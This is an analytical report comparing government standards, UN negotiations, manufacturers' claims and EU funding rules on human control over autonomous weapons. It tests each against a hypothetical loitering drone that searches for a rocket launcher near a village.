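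*UK MoD awards 26 companies contracts to develop AI targeting system*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the British standard "vague to the point of meaninglessness". That is a fair criticism of the standard's wording, which does not exclude any particular weapon. But the standard comes with duties to name accountable people, define limits and assess each mode. An auditor could check whether a team had done these things, though outsiders rarely see the results.

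The ministry has also lost a source of outside scrutiny, its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which brought together academics, a BAE Systems engineer and the head of the campaign group Article 36. The panel held its eleventh meeting on 3 December 2025, ten months after the previous one. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), members asked to meet more often and wanted more emphasis on giving people ways to disagree with the machine. The discussion also raised the danger that human oversight could gradually become secondary to the technology's demands.

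Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reported that the ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group. The ministry has also given £100 million to a taskforce for rapid AI development, which ministers exempted from "standard financial and procedural controls". It isn't clear whether those controls include the approvals in JSP 936. The loss of the panel may matter less than it seems, because the panel had no power to make decisions and, at least up to 2022, had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

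### NATO and its European members

NATO has no rule specifically on who selects a target. Its 2021 AI strategy set six principles for responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the most relevant to weapons, calls for appropriate interaction between humans and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A drone that keeps searching after jamming cuts its radio link would have trouble meeting the second condition unless its own software could recognise the problem and break off. The principles are political commitments, which each ally applies through its own policy and law. Several allies are discussing whether to loosen their limits, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

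In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, France, Germany and several other European governments proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Other autonomous weapons would be legal but regulated. Few armies would want a weapon from the banned group, because commanders want to know what their weapons are doing. The drone searching for a launcher would be regulated rather than banned, because a commander sent it and set its limits. When the talks stalled in 2021, Switzerland, speaking also for Germany, warned that technology could overtake the discussions and complained that some states were abusing the consensus rule, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported.

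### Israel, China, Russia and Ukraine

Israel, whose firms were among the first to export autonomous weapons, has argued in the talks that existing law is enough and that autonomy can help attackers comply with it. It helped block negotiations on a treaty in 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), and opposed binding rules again in 2026. Like the United States, Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires its members to review whether new weapons are legal.

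China supports a ban, but only on a very small category of weapon. A paper it submitted to the UN talks in 2018 listed five basic characteristics of these weapons. Such a weapon is lethal, and it carries out its whole task without human intervention or control. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets, and it learns from its surroundings, extending its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China applied the same list to what it called unacceptable autonomous weapons. Acceptable ones, it said, may be highly autonomous, but people can always suspend them and they comply with the laws of war.

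If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, almost nothing on the market would qualify. The drone that searches for a launcher selects its own target, but it looks for one type of vehicle, and its software doesn't learn in flight. If it also had a stop button, it would meet even fewer of the criteria. Even an old-fashioned landmine, which nobody can recall and which a soldier or a child can set off, would not qualify because it doesn't learn. The list also adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. Many weapons fall between China's two categories because they cannot be stopped after launch but do not evolve, and China's papers leave their status uncertain.

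In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted China among 40 countries calling for new law, with the qualification "on use only". A ban on use alone would leave companies free to develop, build and sell the weapons.

Russia has opposed binding rules more consistently than almost any other state. Stern reported that at the 2021 conference Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. In papers for the talks, it has defined lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance". A loitering munition is arguably ordnance, because the drone itself explodes, so even a strict treaty based on the Russian definition might not cover the weapons that matter most in Ukraine. Russia is thought to use one of them, the Lancet, with software that can find targets, though the Financial Times found the degree of human involvement unclear.

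Ukraine's practice is easier to document than its policy. The Financial Times reports that Ukrainian forces use the Saker Scout, a drone that finds and strikes infantry as well as 47 preset categories of military equipment. The ICRC's proposed treaty would forbid such a weapon from attacking infantry if its software chose which soldiers to attack. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons even when a start-up delivers them straight to the front.

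### What the ICRC would prohibit

The ICRC has proposed the clearest alternative to these national standards. It asks states to adopt a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict all others.

The ICRC proposes prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapons. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Software that keeps learning after deployment is the obvious case, but a simple weapon could also qualify if its user had no idea what it would encounter. The second is weapons that target people. Soldiers can surrender or be wounded, and civilians can take up or lay down arms, so a sensor profile is a poor guide to whether an attack on a person is lawful. Critics can reply that some armies will face infantry assaults in places with no civilians, and that remote operators under fire also make mistakes.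 But the ICRC's objection is partly ethical, and better sensors would not remove the ethical concern.

For the weapons that remain legal, the ICRC wants limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of use, as well as human supervision with the ability to intervene. A British project team would write down similar limits under JSP 936, but the ICRC would fix some of them in law for everybody, while Britain leaves each one to its own officials.

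The table applies each standard to the same case, the drone that searches for a rocket launcher near a village and attacks without further approval.

| Standard | Main requirement | Would it allow the searching drone? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes, after senior review or a waiver | Binds the Pentagon |
| Britain | "Context-appropriate human involvement" that gives meaningful human control | Possibly, if officials find the preset limits tight enough | Binds ministry staff |
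| NATO | Appropriate human-machine interaction and a way to disengage | Probably, though a lost radio link creates a problem | Political commitment |
| France and Germany | No weapons completely outside human control and the chain of command | Yes, with restrictions | Proposal from 2022 |
| China | No weapons with all five listed characteristics | Yes | Position in UN talks |
| Russia | Compliance with existing law | Yes, if the attack is otherwise lawful | Position in UN talks |
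| ICRC | No unpredictable weapons, none that target people, strict limits on the rest | No, because civilians live nearby | Proposed treaty |

None of the governments in the table would clearly forbid the drone. All of them would require its use to comply with the law of war, and a commander who sent it to a busy village road might well break that law. But the attacker would have to judge this for each attack beforehand, and a court might judge it afterwards. The ICRC's proposal would forbid using the drone there simply because the village is present.

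### The case for and against binding rules

Britain's main argument against a new treaty is that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every weapon, and states that belong to Additional Protocol I must already review new weapons before using them. Britain also argues in its submission that autonomous systems could protect civilians better by improving the evidence behind decisions and their timing. In 2022 the ministry added that definitions of full and partial autonomy would be hard to agree on, and that technology might make them redundant or easy to circumvent.

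The United States has made a related case for a non-binding text. Its delegation argued in 2021 that such a text would help clarify what the law already requires and promote standards of responsible behaviour. It proposed a code of conduct, which won little support. Human Rights Watch answered that voluntary measures would enable the widespread development and use of autonomous weapons.

Britain is right that existing law applies, but it does not address lawyers' disagreement about how the law applies, above all about whether a user can verify a target before launch. General principles have not settled this. A treaty could settle it, and so in theory could an agreed interpretation such as Britain and the United States prefer, but states that find the present uncertainty useful have little reason to accept either.

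Supporters of a treaty also argue that it is easier to ban a weapon early. In an August appeal to governments, the ICRC (2026) cites blinding lasers, which states prohibited before their use became widespread. The precedent is encouraging but not very close. Few armies depended on blinding lasers, whereas navies have relied on autonomous guns for decades, and both sides in Ukraine are adding autonomy to drones because jamming defeats remote control. The comparison works better for autonomous weapons that target people, which are still fairly rare, than for autonomous weapons in general.

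The disagreement about who must take part is harder to resolve. Britain defends consensus because it thinks all the countries developing these weapons, or likely to, should negotiate the rules and be bound by them. A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out several of the states that build the most advanced systems. Human Rights Watch points instead to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which willing states negotiated separately. Those treaties put pressure on governments that never joined, but in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Limits on autonomy would also be harder to police than a ban on mines, since a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting.

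### The UN talks up to November 2026

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations on a new treaty in 2021. The parties agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

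In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts the more specific job of formulating, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. This wording let the experts discuss what the rules should contain without first settling whether the rules would be binding.

The chair circulated a draft in December 2025, and consultations in early 2026 exposed disagreements that run through all the national standards. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, some participants complained that the draft had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons and any weapon that did not allow meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The longer phrase borrows from both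 British and American vocabulary, which helps to explain why many states could accept it. It also shares their weakness, because someone still has to decide what is appropriate.

When the experts met in March 2026, support for using the draft as the basis for negotiations grew from more than 40 states to more than 70 by the end of the week, after a group of African states joined, according to the peace organisation WILPF. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, a United Nations transcript shows. States that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could both accept the report, because the mandate had left its legal consequences open.

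Those consequences were the main dispute when the parties met in Geneva in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters. The ICRC says 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee in October for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, though some of them may not want the instrument to bind them.

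On 21 November the conference reached a compromise that gives the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding text was still possible. António Guterres, the secretary-general, had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Among campaigners, Beatrice Fihn of Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

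The decision marks a change because the experts must now draft an instrument, not just elements that might go into one. It places no new duty on any army or manufacturer in the meantime. The consensus rule will still apply when the two years end in 2028, so any party that objects to the draft, or to making it binding, will be able to block it. Supporters could then take the text to the General Assembly or negotiate a treaty among themselves, though the largest producers might stay outside it.

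## What companies say about human control of their weapons

Most of what outsiders know about the human role in a commercial weapon comes from the company that sells it. Product pages, press releases and interviews are a decent guide to what the weapon can do and which decisions the company expects people to make, but not to how a particular army will set it up. They also usually describe an attack that goes well, with clear video and a working radio link.

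### Anduril's Bolt-M

Anduril has said more than most companies about how its strike drone, Bolt-M, divides work between the operator and the software. Bolt-M is a quadcopter that a soldier carries in a backpack. It can fly for about 40 minutes and carry up to three pounds of munitions. According to Anduril (2024), the operator decides where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. The software flies the drone and tracks the target. The company lists light vehicles, trenches and soldiers on foot among the targets.

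The operator chooses a target by drawing a box around it on a touchscreen, according to Defence Leaders' *Anduril unveils Bolt new autonomous UAV*. Anduril calls the tracking "target-agnostic", which suggests that the software follows whatever is in the box without identifying it and leaves identification to the operator. Dan Leighton, who runs Anduril's precision weapons business, said in TWZ's *Inside Anduril’s Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program* (2026) that he can recognise colleagues' faces in the video when the drone is nearby. An operator who decides that a person is a civilian can fly the drone home and put it back in the backpack. This is an advantage over a one-way munition, because calling off an attack doesn't waste the weapon.

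Anduril's launch material, reproduced in *Anduril Unveils Bolt & Bolt-M Drones*, promises that Bolt-M will keep guiding itself to the target if the radio link to the operator fails after the order to strike. TWZ's *Bolt-M Aims To Make Kamikaze Drone Attacks More User Friendly, Effective* points out that this makes the drone much less vulnerable to jammers on the vehicles it attacks. Leighton described the feature as autonomy that bridges gaps in communications while leaving a human in the loop for the critical choices. That is accurate up to the order to strike, but if the link then fails, the operator can no longer call off the attack. Anduril doesn't state whether an operator who still has a link can stop the final dive.

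The drone can also follow a target from a distance, even when something briefly hides the target. If a van goes behind a building and a similar van comes out, the operator has to notice the switch, because software that follows any object with a box drawn around it may not detect the change.

Leighton argued that operators who don't have to fly the drone can spend their time studying the target, which reduces collateral damage. This is plausible, though he gave no error rates. Armies could also use the spare attention to give each operator more drones, and Bolt-M can already manoeuvre in groups.

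### Fury and Hivemind

Fury is an uncrewed jet that Anduril designed to fly alongside piloted fighters. The US Air Force, which calls it the FQ-44, ordered it into production in June 2026. Anduril's Lattice software lets one person direct several such aircraft.

Anduril's Jason Levin told Janes that Fury flies with an operator "'on the loop' but not in it", but he was talking about flying the aircraft, not firing its weapons. The term "semi-autonomous" causes the same confusion, because an aircraft could meet either Anduril's definition or the Pentagon's without meeting the other. Anduril uses it to mean that nobody is steering Fury with a stick and throttle. The Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

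The best evidence about Fury's weapons comes from its first missile shot, at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) quotes Anduril's Mark Shushnar as saying that Lattice took in a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage that target, and Fury fired as instructed. In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that only a human will decide to release a weapon. In the same release, General Dale White said that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

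Both statements can be true if the pilot picks one enemy aircraft and the software gets into position and times the shot. They would be much harder to reconcile if the pilot set only an area of sky and a type of aircraft. The release doesn't define the parameters. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October an F-22 pilot controlled a Fury in flight with "high-level directives", but that phrase doesn't specify how much the pilot decided either.

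Human control may also vary by customer. Christian Brose, Anduril's president, said in Defence Connect's *Anduril’s Fury unmanned fighter limited only by Australian ‘government policy’* (2025) that targeting is a policy decision for governments. He added that the company believes the use of force must always remain a human decision, but he didn't claim that the aircraft enforces this. Janes reports that a European Fury could be configured to each country's command systems and operational constraints, so two air forces might fly the same jet under different rules.

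Shield AI, another American start-up, makes Hivemind, a software pilot that runs on other firms' aircraft, including Fury. In a statement in The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026), the company said Hivemind can "reroute around or engage dynamic obstacles" and respond to unexpected conditions as part of a human-machine team. "Engage" could mean attacking or just dealing with an obstacle, and the humans and software in such a team can divide decisions in many ways.

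In *Compliance by Design I* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, writes that Hivemind's operator sets the overall intent and can intervene in real time, while the software proposes courses of action but doesn't authorise lethal force by itself. The article is the first in his five-part series on how arms makers build the law of war into their products, written for the Lieber Institute, a legal centre at the US military academy at West Point.

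### European, Turkish and Chinese products

When the German company Helsing launched its HX-2 strike drone in December 2024, it said the drone could search for, re-identify and engage targets without a data connection, while a human operator stayed "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. Unlike an operator on the loop, an operator in the loop must approve each attack, which is impossible without a connection unless the approval came earlier. The word "re-identify" suggests that a person has already chosen the target, but the drone might also "search for" targets that no one has chosen.

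Rheinmetall is clearer about its FV-014, a portable strike drone for which the German armed forces awarded a €2.4 billion framework contract in April 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design IV* (2026) describes a human-in-the-loop design in which the operator stays involved at all times, analyses targets and can abort the mission if conditions change. This requires a constant link to the drone, and the description doesn't cover what the drone does if that link is lost.

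Much less information is available on Kizilelma, a jet-powered combat drone from the Turkish firm Baykar. Trevithick reports that in December 2025 it launched two air-to-air missiles, one of them at a real target drone, several months before Fury's first shot. He doesn't identify who selected the target or approved the launch. Baykar advertises automatic take-off and landing, but neither feature indicates how targeting works.

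China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company, demonstrated its Atlas swarm in March 2026. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026), one operator directed up to 96 drones, and the company claimed that its algorithms could tell targets apart, divide up tasks and carry out precision strikes autonomously. These claims don't establish whether the operator approves each attack. If every drone found a target and the operator spent ten seconds on each, approving all 96 attacks would take 16 minutes. There might be fewer attacks, since some drones would probably be scouting, but a swarm of this size still makes it harder to approve each one individually.

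### Harpy, Harop and the other Israeli munitions

Israel's three big arms makers, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), Elbit and Rafael, generally describe their loitering munitions as having a human in the loop who decides whether to attack and can abort. Mako's *Compliance by Design V* (Lieber Institute, 2026) covers the main products.

Elbit's SkyStriker flies to an area, loiters and tracks by itself, but an operator designates the targets it attacks. If the operator calls off the attack, the drone can go around and try again. Software in Rafael's L-Spike recognises possible targets while the missile loiters. The operator then identifies the target on daylight or infrared video and authorises the final dive. One operator can supervise up to four missiles at once, which could be hard to do well if two of them found targets at the same moment.

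IAI's Harpy family shows why a product's name may not be enough to classify it. Harop searches an assigned area by itself while a remote crew supervises and can stop the attack. As IAI describes it, Harop is a semi-autonomous weapon under the American directive because a person chooses the particular target. Related models such as Mini-Harpy offer a choice between this kind of control and a more autonomous mode against radars, in which the target profile is a radar emission. The original Harpy worked this way, homing in on a matching signal with no further approval after launch. Such a weapon is autonomous if its user has chosen only a type of radar and a search area.

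Even the anti-radar mode might not always fall in the same category. If scouts have located a particular air-defence battery, a commander could argue that its radars are a "specific target group" and that a drone sent against them is semi-autonomous. The crew would then need tactics that limit the seeker to those radars, because the drone might otherwise attack a nearby battery that switched on its radar first.

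The more autonomous mode may be the less dangerous one. Military radars in open country are among the easiest targets to tell apart from civilian objects, and an operator with ten seconds of poor video of a town could easily select a worse target than a Harpy would in a desert. But a drone that homes in on a radar's signal cannot detect that the radar is parked beside a clinic.

### How the products compare

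The entries for FV-014, Atlas and the Israeli products are based on Mako's summaries of what their makers have published or claimed. "Not stated" means the public descriptions above do not settle the point.

| Product | Who selects the target | Who approves the attack | What the machine does alone | Can a person abort? | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril Fury with Lattice | Operator, in the 2026 missile test | Human operator | Flies, takes in target tracks, runs the firing sequence within set parameters | Not stated | Not stated |
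| Anduril Bolt-M | Operator | Operator | Flies, tracks, steers the final attack | Yes before the dive; not stated during it | Continues an attack already ordered |
| Shield AI Hivemind | Not stated | A human, according to Mako | Flies, reroutes, coordinates with other aircraft | Yes, according to Mako | Not stated |
| Helsing HX-2 | Not stated | Operator "in or on the loop" | Searches for, re-identifies and engages targets | Not stated | Can still search and engage |
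| Rheinmetall FV-014 | Operator | Operator | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| IAI Harpy family, anti-radar mode | Software, by matching a radar signal | The person who launches it, if nobody approves later | Searches and homes in on a radar | Not stated | Not stated |
| IAI Harop | Operator | Operator | Searches and loiters in a set area | Yes | Not stated |
| Elbit SkyStriker | Operator | Operator | Navigates, loiters, tracks | Yes, and it can attack again | Not stated |
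| Rafael L-Spike | Operator, with software suggestions | Operator | Loiters, recognises possible targets | Yes | Not stated; Rafael relies on hardened links |
| Baykar Kizilelma | Not stated | Not stated | Takes off and lands; role in targeting not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| CETC Atlas | Not stated; CETC claims software can tell targets apart | Not stated | Divides tasks, changes formation, strikes | Not stated | Not stated |

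Bolt-M, FV-014, Harop, SkyStriker and L-Spike would all be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09 if armies used them as advertised, because an operator would choose the particular target. This includes SkyStriker, even though it is described as "fully autonomous" in navigation and tracking.

As Anduril described the missile test, Fury was semi-autonomous. The Air Force has promised that a human will decide on every weapon release, which suggests that it intends to keep Fury in that category. But a pilot who authorised attacks on any bomber in an area would be using Fury as an autonomous weapon. Hivemind has no category of its own because the directive classifies weapon systems, and Hivemind is software that can fly either a scout or an armed jet.

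HX-2 would be semi-autonomous if, after losing its link, it looked only for a target that a person had already picked, and autonomous if it could attack another vehicle of the same type. A stop button might make it operator-supervised, but only while the link worked. Atlas could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether its operator selects each target. The account of Kizilelma's missile test has too little detail to support even a guess.

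The column on lost links has the most gaps, although jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. A company can have a good reason not to disclose this information, since an enemy who knew that a drone aborts when it loses its signal would know how to defeat it. Buyers can ask in private, but outsiders have to judge claims about human control without knowing whether that control continues under jamming.

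### Mako's comparison of national industries

Mako compares national industries by whether they practise "compliance by design". By this he means turning the law of war into technical features and records that a reviewer can check, starting early in development. Such features include software that rules out certain targets, limits on where a weapon can operate, and automatic aborts.

He finds little of this in Israel. The main safeguards in the Israeli munitions are live video, a supervising operator and the ability to abort an attack. The companies' public materials don't mention fixed limits that would stop an attack if, for instance, the software's confidence in a target were too low. The operator therefore has to make nearly all the legal judgments in real time. The design can support careful attacks when communication links hold and targets appear slowly, but it has few technical safeguards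 for a fast battle with heavy jamming. Exports add to the problem because a foreign army that buys the munitions doesn't automatically get the Israeli army's training and supervision.

Mako also writes that Israeli firms use autonomy only for navigation, persistence and detection, and leave lethal force entirely to people. This is too generous to the firms, because it doesn't fit the Harpy family's anti-radar mode, which he describes in the same article.

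He views American companies more favourably, and thinks the most mature public examples of legal review built into software and testing come from the United States. He says that Lattice "only proposes actions" and that its interface lets commanders confirm a target and weigh the expected civilian harm before they approve an attack. He also cites Hivemind's runtime monitors, which keep the software within set bounds, and a February 2026 flight in which Fury switched between the two firms' software.

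Much of this reading depends on the companies' own statements. Mako's account of the flight and the simulations before it closely follows Anduril's, which is relayed in Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril’s YFQ-44A completes flight with dual mission autonomy software*. The pairing of Fury with Lattice was also less established than his article suggests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* noted at the time that the Air Force wasn't considering Lattice for the first batch of these drones. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* reports that the Air Force has since chosen Lattice for the programme's next phase. It also repeats Anduril's claim that the company's tools help pilots understand why the aircraft makes particular decisions, but an independent test of pilots' understanding would be much better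 evidence.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* disclosed that Anduril paid for reporters to travel to a demonstration in which one person gave fairly simple directions to several combat drones.

The claim that the software "only proposes actions" is also hard to reconcile with General White's description of an aircraft that runs the firing sequence by itself. A person may well authorise every shot, but software that then carries out the attack does more than propose it.

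The larger problem is that Mako seems to hold the two countries to different standards. He faults Israeli firms for lacking fixed, auditable thresholds for telling targets apart or judging proportionality, yet he identifies none in Lattice or Hivemind. A monitor that keeps an aircraft within safe bounds can't detect whether a truck is carrying soldiers or a family, so the American systems also depend on an operator's judgment for that. The export problem also applies to Fury if, as Brose says, each government decides how to use it. The best-supported difference is probably in the evidence available. American firms have published more about their software and testing, while Israeli weapons have combat records that show their weaknesses.

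In the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026), Mako warns that an operator on the loop may not exercise meaningful judgment while supervising several aircraft in a fast operation. He adds that proprietary algorithms limit how closely government lawyers can examine the software. These caveats weaken his favourable conclusion more than he acknowledges, because they concern the features he praises.

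Mako places Europe near the United States in ambition but sees a fragmented industry struggling to apply common standards. His clearest European example of built-in legal limits is the Future Combat Air System, a joint fighter programme in which lawyers had to sign off before engineers settled major questions such as how much autonomy to allow. The fighter itself has since failed without reaching service, and Mako doubts that such heavy requirements can carry over to cheap, disposable drones.

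He finds official support for human control in China but almost no public evidence of safeguards in the designs. He notes that the armed drones China has exported so far work mainly as remotely piloted aircraft. Their operators may have more direct control than the crew of a more transparent Western system, so a lack of published safeguards doesn't by itself mean that a weapon is more autonomous.

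### Company ethics statements

Companies write about ethics more readily than about the law of war. Bruun and Goussac, two researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found few references to the law of war on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Shield AI, Helsing, BAE Systems and Lockheed Martin. Several firms, including Helsing, present themselves as ethical or responsible, but none of them mentions legal compliance in doing so.

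A company may have lawyers even if its website doesn't mention them, and its engineers may follow legal requirements that the customer supplies. But the companies' statements give a buyer little to check. There is no agreed test for "ethical", but a buyer could ask for a weapon's error rate on civilian vehicles. Bruun and Goussac recommend that governments verify suppliers' claims through independent testing, legal reviews and contracts that require disclosure. They also warn that no design can guarantee lawful use, since even a well-designed weapon can cause unlawful harm in a place its makers didn't plan for.

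Companies can also drop their principles, because a voluntary pledge binds them only as long as their managers want it to. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* concludes that technology and arms firms have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines. That conclusion is sweeping, and both groups campaign on these issues.

### The executives' case and the replies

Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, makes the best-known argument for smarter weapons. He asks what moral high ground there is in a landmine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*). On Fox News he argued that life-and-death decisions are too important not to use the best technology available, whatever it is. Thubron, in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*, took this as support for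 letting machines make those decisions. An Anduril spokesperson said that Luckey's landmine remark didn't mean robots should be programmed to kill people on their own, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted on Slashdot.

Luckey's argument is very strong when autonomous weapons are compared with landmines, since almost any ability to recognise a bus would be an improvement. But most of the products in the table would replace missiles or drones that people fly by hand, and a drone pilot with decent video can already tell a bus from a tank. Luckey would need to compare the mistakes made by autonomous weapons and by such pilots under the same conditions to show that autonomy is better.

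Leighton's comparison with hand-flown drones is closer to the right one. He told TWZ that one user had seen up to 80 percent of them fail on some strike missions, and that operators often launch five or ten at one target. Drones that hit more reliably could mean fewer stray warheads. This is a good argument for letting software steer towards a target a person has chosen, but it doesn't support letting the software choose, because a perfectly accurate drone can still hit the wrong vehicle.

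Executives don't all agree. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told TechCrunch in 2024 that American weapons would never be fully autonomous, in the sense of an algorithm making the final decision to kill. "No one wants that," he said. Five days later, Luckey made the landmine argument in a talk at Pepperdine University.

Luckey had earlier promised a Sydney audience that Anduril would always have a human in the loop, with a person "directly responsible" for any life-or-death decision. At the same event he predicted wars with perhaps billions of robots, too many for people to pilot individually. Scott-Stevenson, in *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, considers the promise at odds with the prediction. Both could hold, because a person can be responsible for an attack without piloting the drone or even seeing the target. But the promise is then much weaker than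 it sounds, since a commander who sends out a thousand drones is responsible for every strike but may not approve any of them individually.

In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Luckey also argued that elected governments should set such limits. In his view, a company that adds its own criteria to those in law when deciding whom to work with would give its executives control over foreign policy. Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, reports that Luckey would hold this position whichever party was in power. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), he also objects that if every supplier sets its own conditions, planners have to check each operation against several companies' rules, which could be a serious burden in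 wartime.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demands. He was claiming a supplier's right to refuse to take part, which is narrower than a right to set national policy. The government could still buy elsewhere, and it soon reached agreements with OpenAI and xAI. Luckey's worry is more justified when a company is the only supplier, as Anthropic had been for some of this work. OpenAI says its own agreement contains the same safeguards, so the Pentagon may have objected to more than the limits.

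The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that AI-related defence contractors have donated generously to elected officials, so the industry helps to choose the people who write its rules. These donations don't make the officials' decisions illegitimate, but they weaken the companies' claim that they merely follow the rules that voters' representatives set.

Bruun and Goussac agree with Luckey that the duty to follow the law of war rests mainly with states, but they see this as a reason for governments to examine suppliers more closely. Engineers still decide how confident the software must be before it labels something a target, and the choice of training data affects what it recognises. A minister who wants a human to approve every attack may never learn, for example, that a drone's default settings give that person ten seconds and a cropped picture.

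## What contracts, funding rules and usage terms require

A government can make human control a condition of a grant, an export licence or a purchase instead of relying on a company's promise. Suppliers can also set conditions in their terms of use. These conditions work only if someone can detect a breach and act on it. A funder can refuse to pay for a weapon but has little say over how armies later use it, and a supplier may forbid uses it cannot detect. Government buyers have the most power to require a human approval step. In 2026 the American government used its power as a buyer mainly to stop suppliers from limiting what it could do.

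### The European Defence Fund

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) is the legal basis for the European Defence Fund, which has about €9.5 billion to spend on defence research and development between 2021 and 2027. Article 10(6) bars the Fund from helping companies develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions". The ban applies only to "strikes against humans", and the Fund may still pay for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". The same article excludes products that international law prohibits.

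In *The European Defence Fund*, a policy note for the campaign group Article 36, Turek (2024) calls this the first legally binding act at international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons. But its scope is narrow. The loitering munition that searches for a rocket launcher near a village has a target profile that describes a vehicle, so its manufacturer could argue that it doesn't carry out strikes against humans, even though launchers usually have crews. The munition also has a mode in which an operator approves each attack, which arguably gives it "the possibility" of meaningful human control whichever mode an army uses. A firm that developed only the recognition software could also argue that it was making a component, not a weapon.

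The regulation doesn't define meaningful human control, so officials have to interpret it for each proposal. They could easily refuse a drone that hunted infantry and had no approval mode. The exception for countermeasures is harder to interpret. A gun that shoots down missiles doesn't strike people, so it wouldn't need an exception. The wording may therefore matter most for defensive weapons that could also hit someone.

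Enforcement begins when applicants write an ethics self-assessment, which the European Commission screens with help from independent experts. The Commission must reject proposals it finds ethically unacceptable. The funding agreement must state the conditions under which a company may do sensitive work. Setting these conditions is probably the most useful power in the regulation, because an agreement could require a prototype that cannot attack without an operator's approval.

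ENAAT (2025), a European network of groups that campaign against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". It also notes that the EU excluded no companies from the Fund's 2021 call under its general financial rules. This is weak evidence about the ethics checks, because they are separate from those rules and companies may have held back doubtful proposals. The criticism of self-assessment is stronger, because a reviewer who relies on the manufacturer's description may never learn of a search mode that the manufacturer doesn't plan to advertise.

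The Fund also has limited influence over the finished weapon. It doesn't pay for production or use, and the EU doesn't own what companies develop with its money. The EU's basic share of a prototype's eligible costs is at most 20 percent, although bonuses can raise it, so a company whose government is willing to fund it could do without the grant. But from the prototype stage on, applicants must show that at least two participating countries intend to buy the product or use the technology, and the work must follow technical specifications that the countries involved have agreed. A requirement that an operator approve each attack would fit naturally in those specifications. The condition may also apply more widely than before, since an amendment of December 2025 opened the Fund to Ukraine, where jamming gives companies a strong reason to automate.

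### Export licences after delivery

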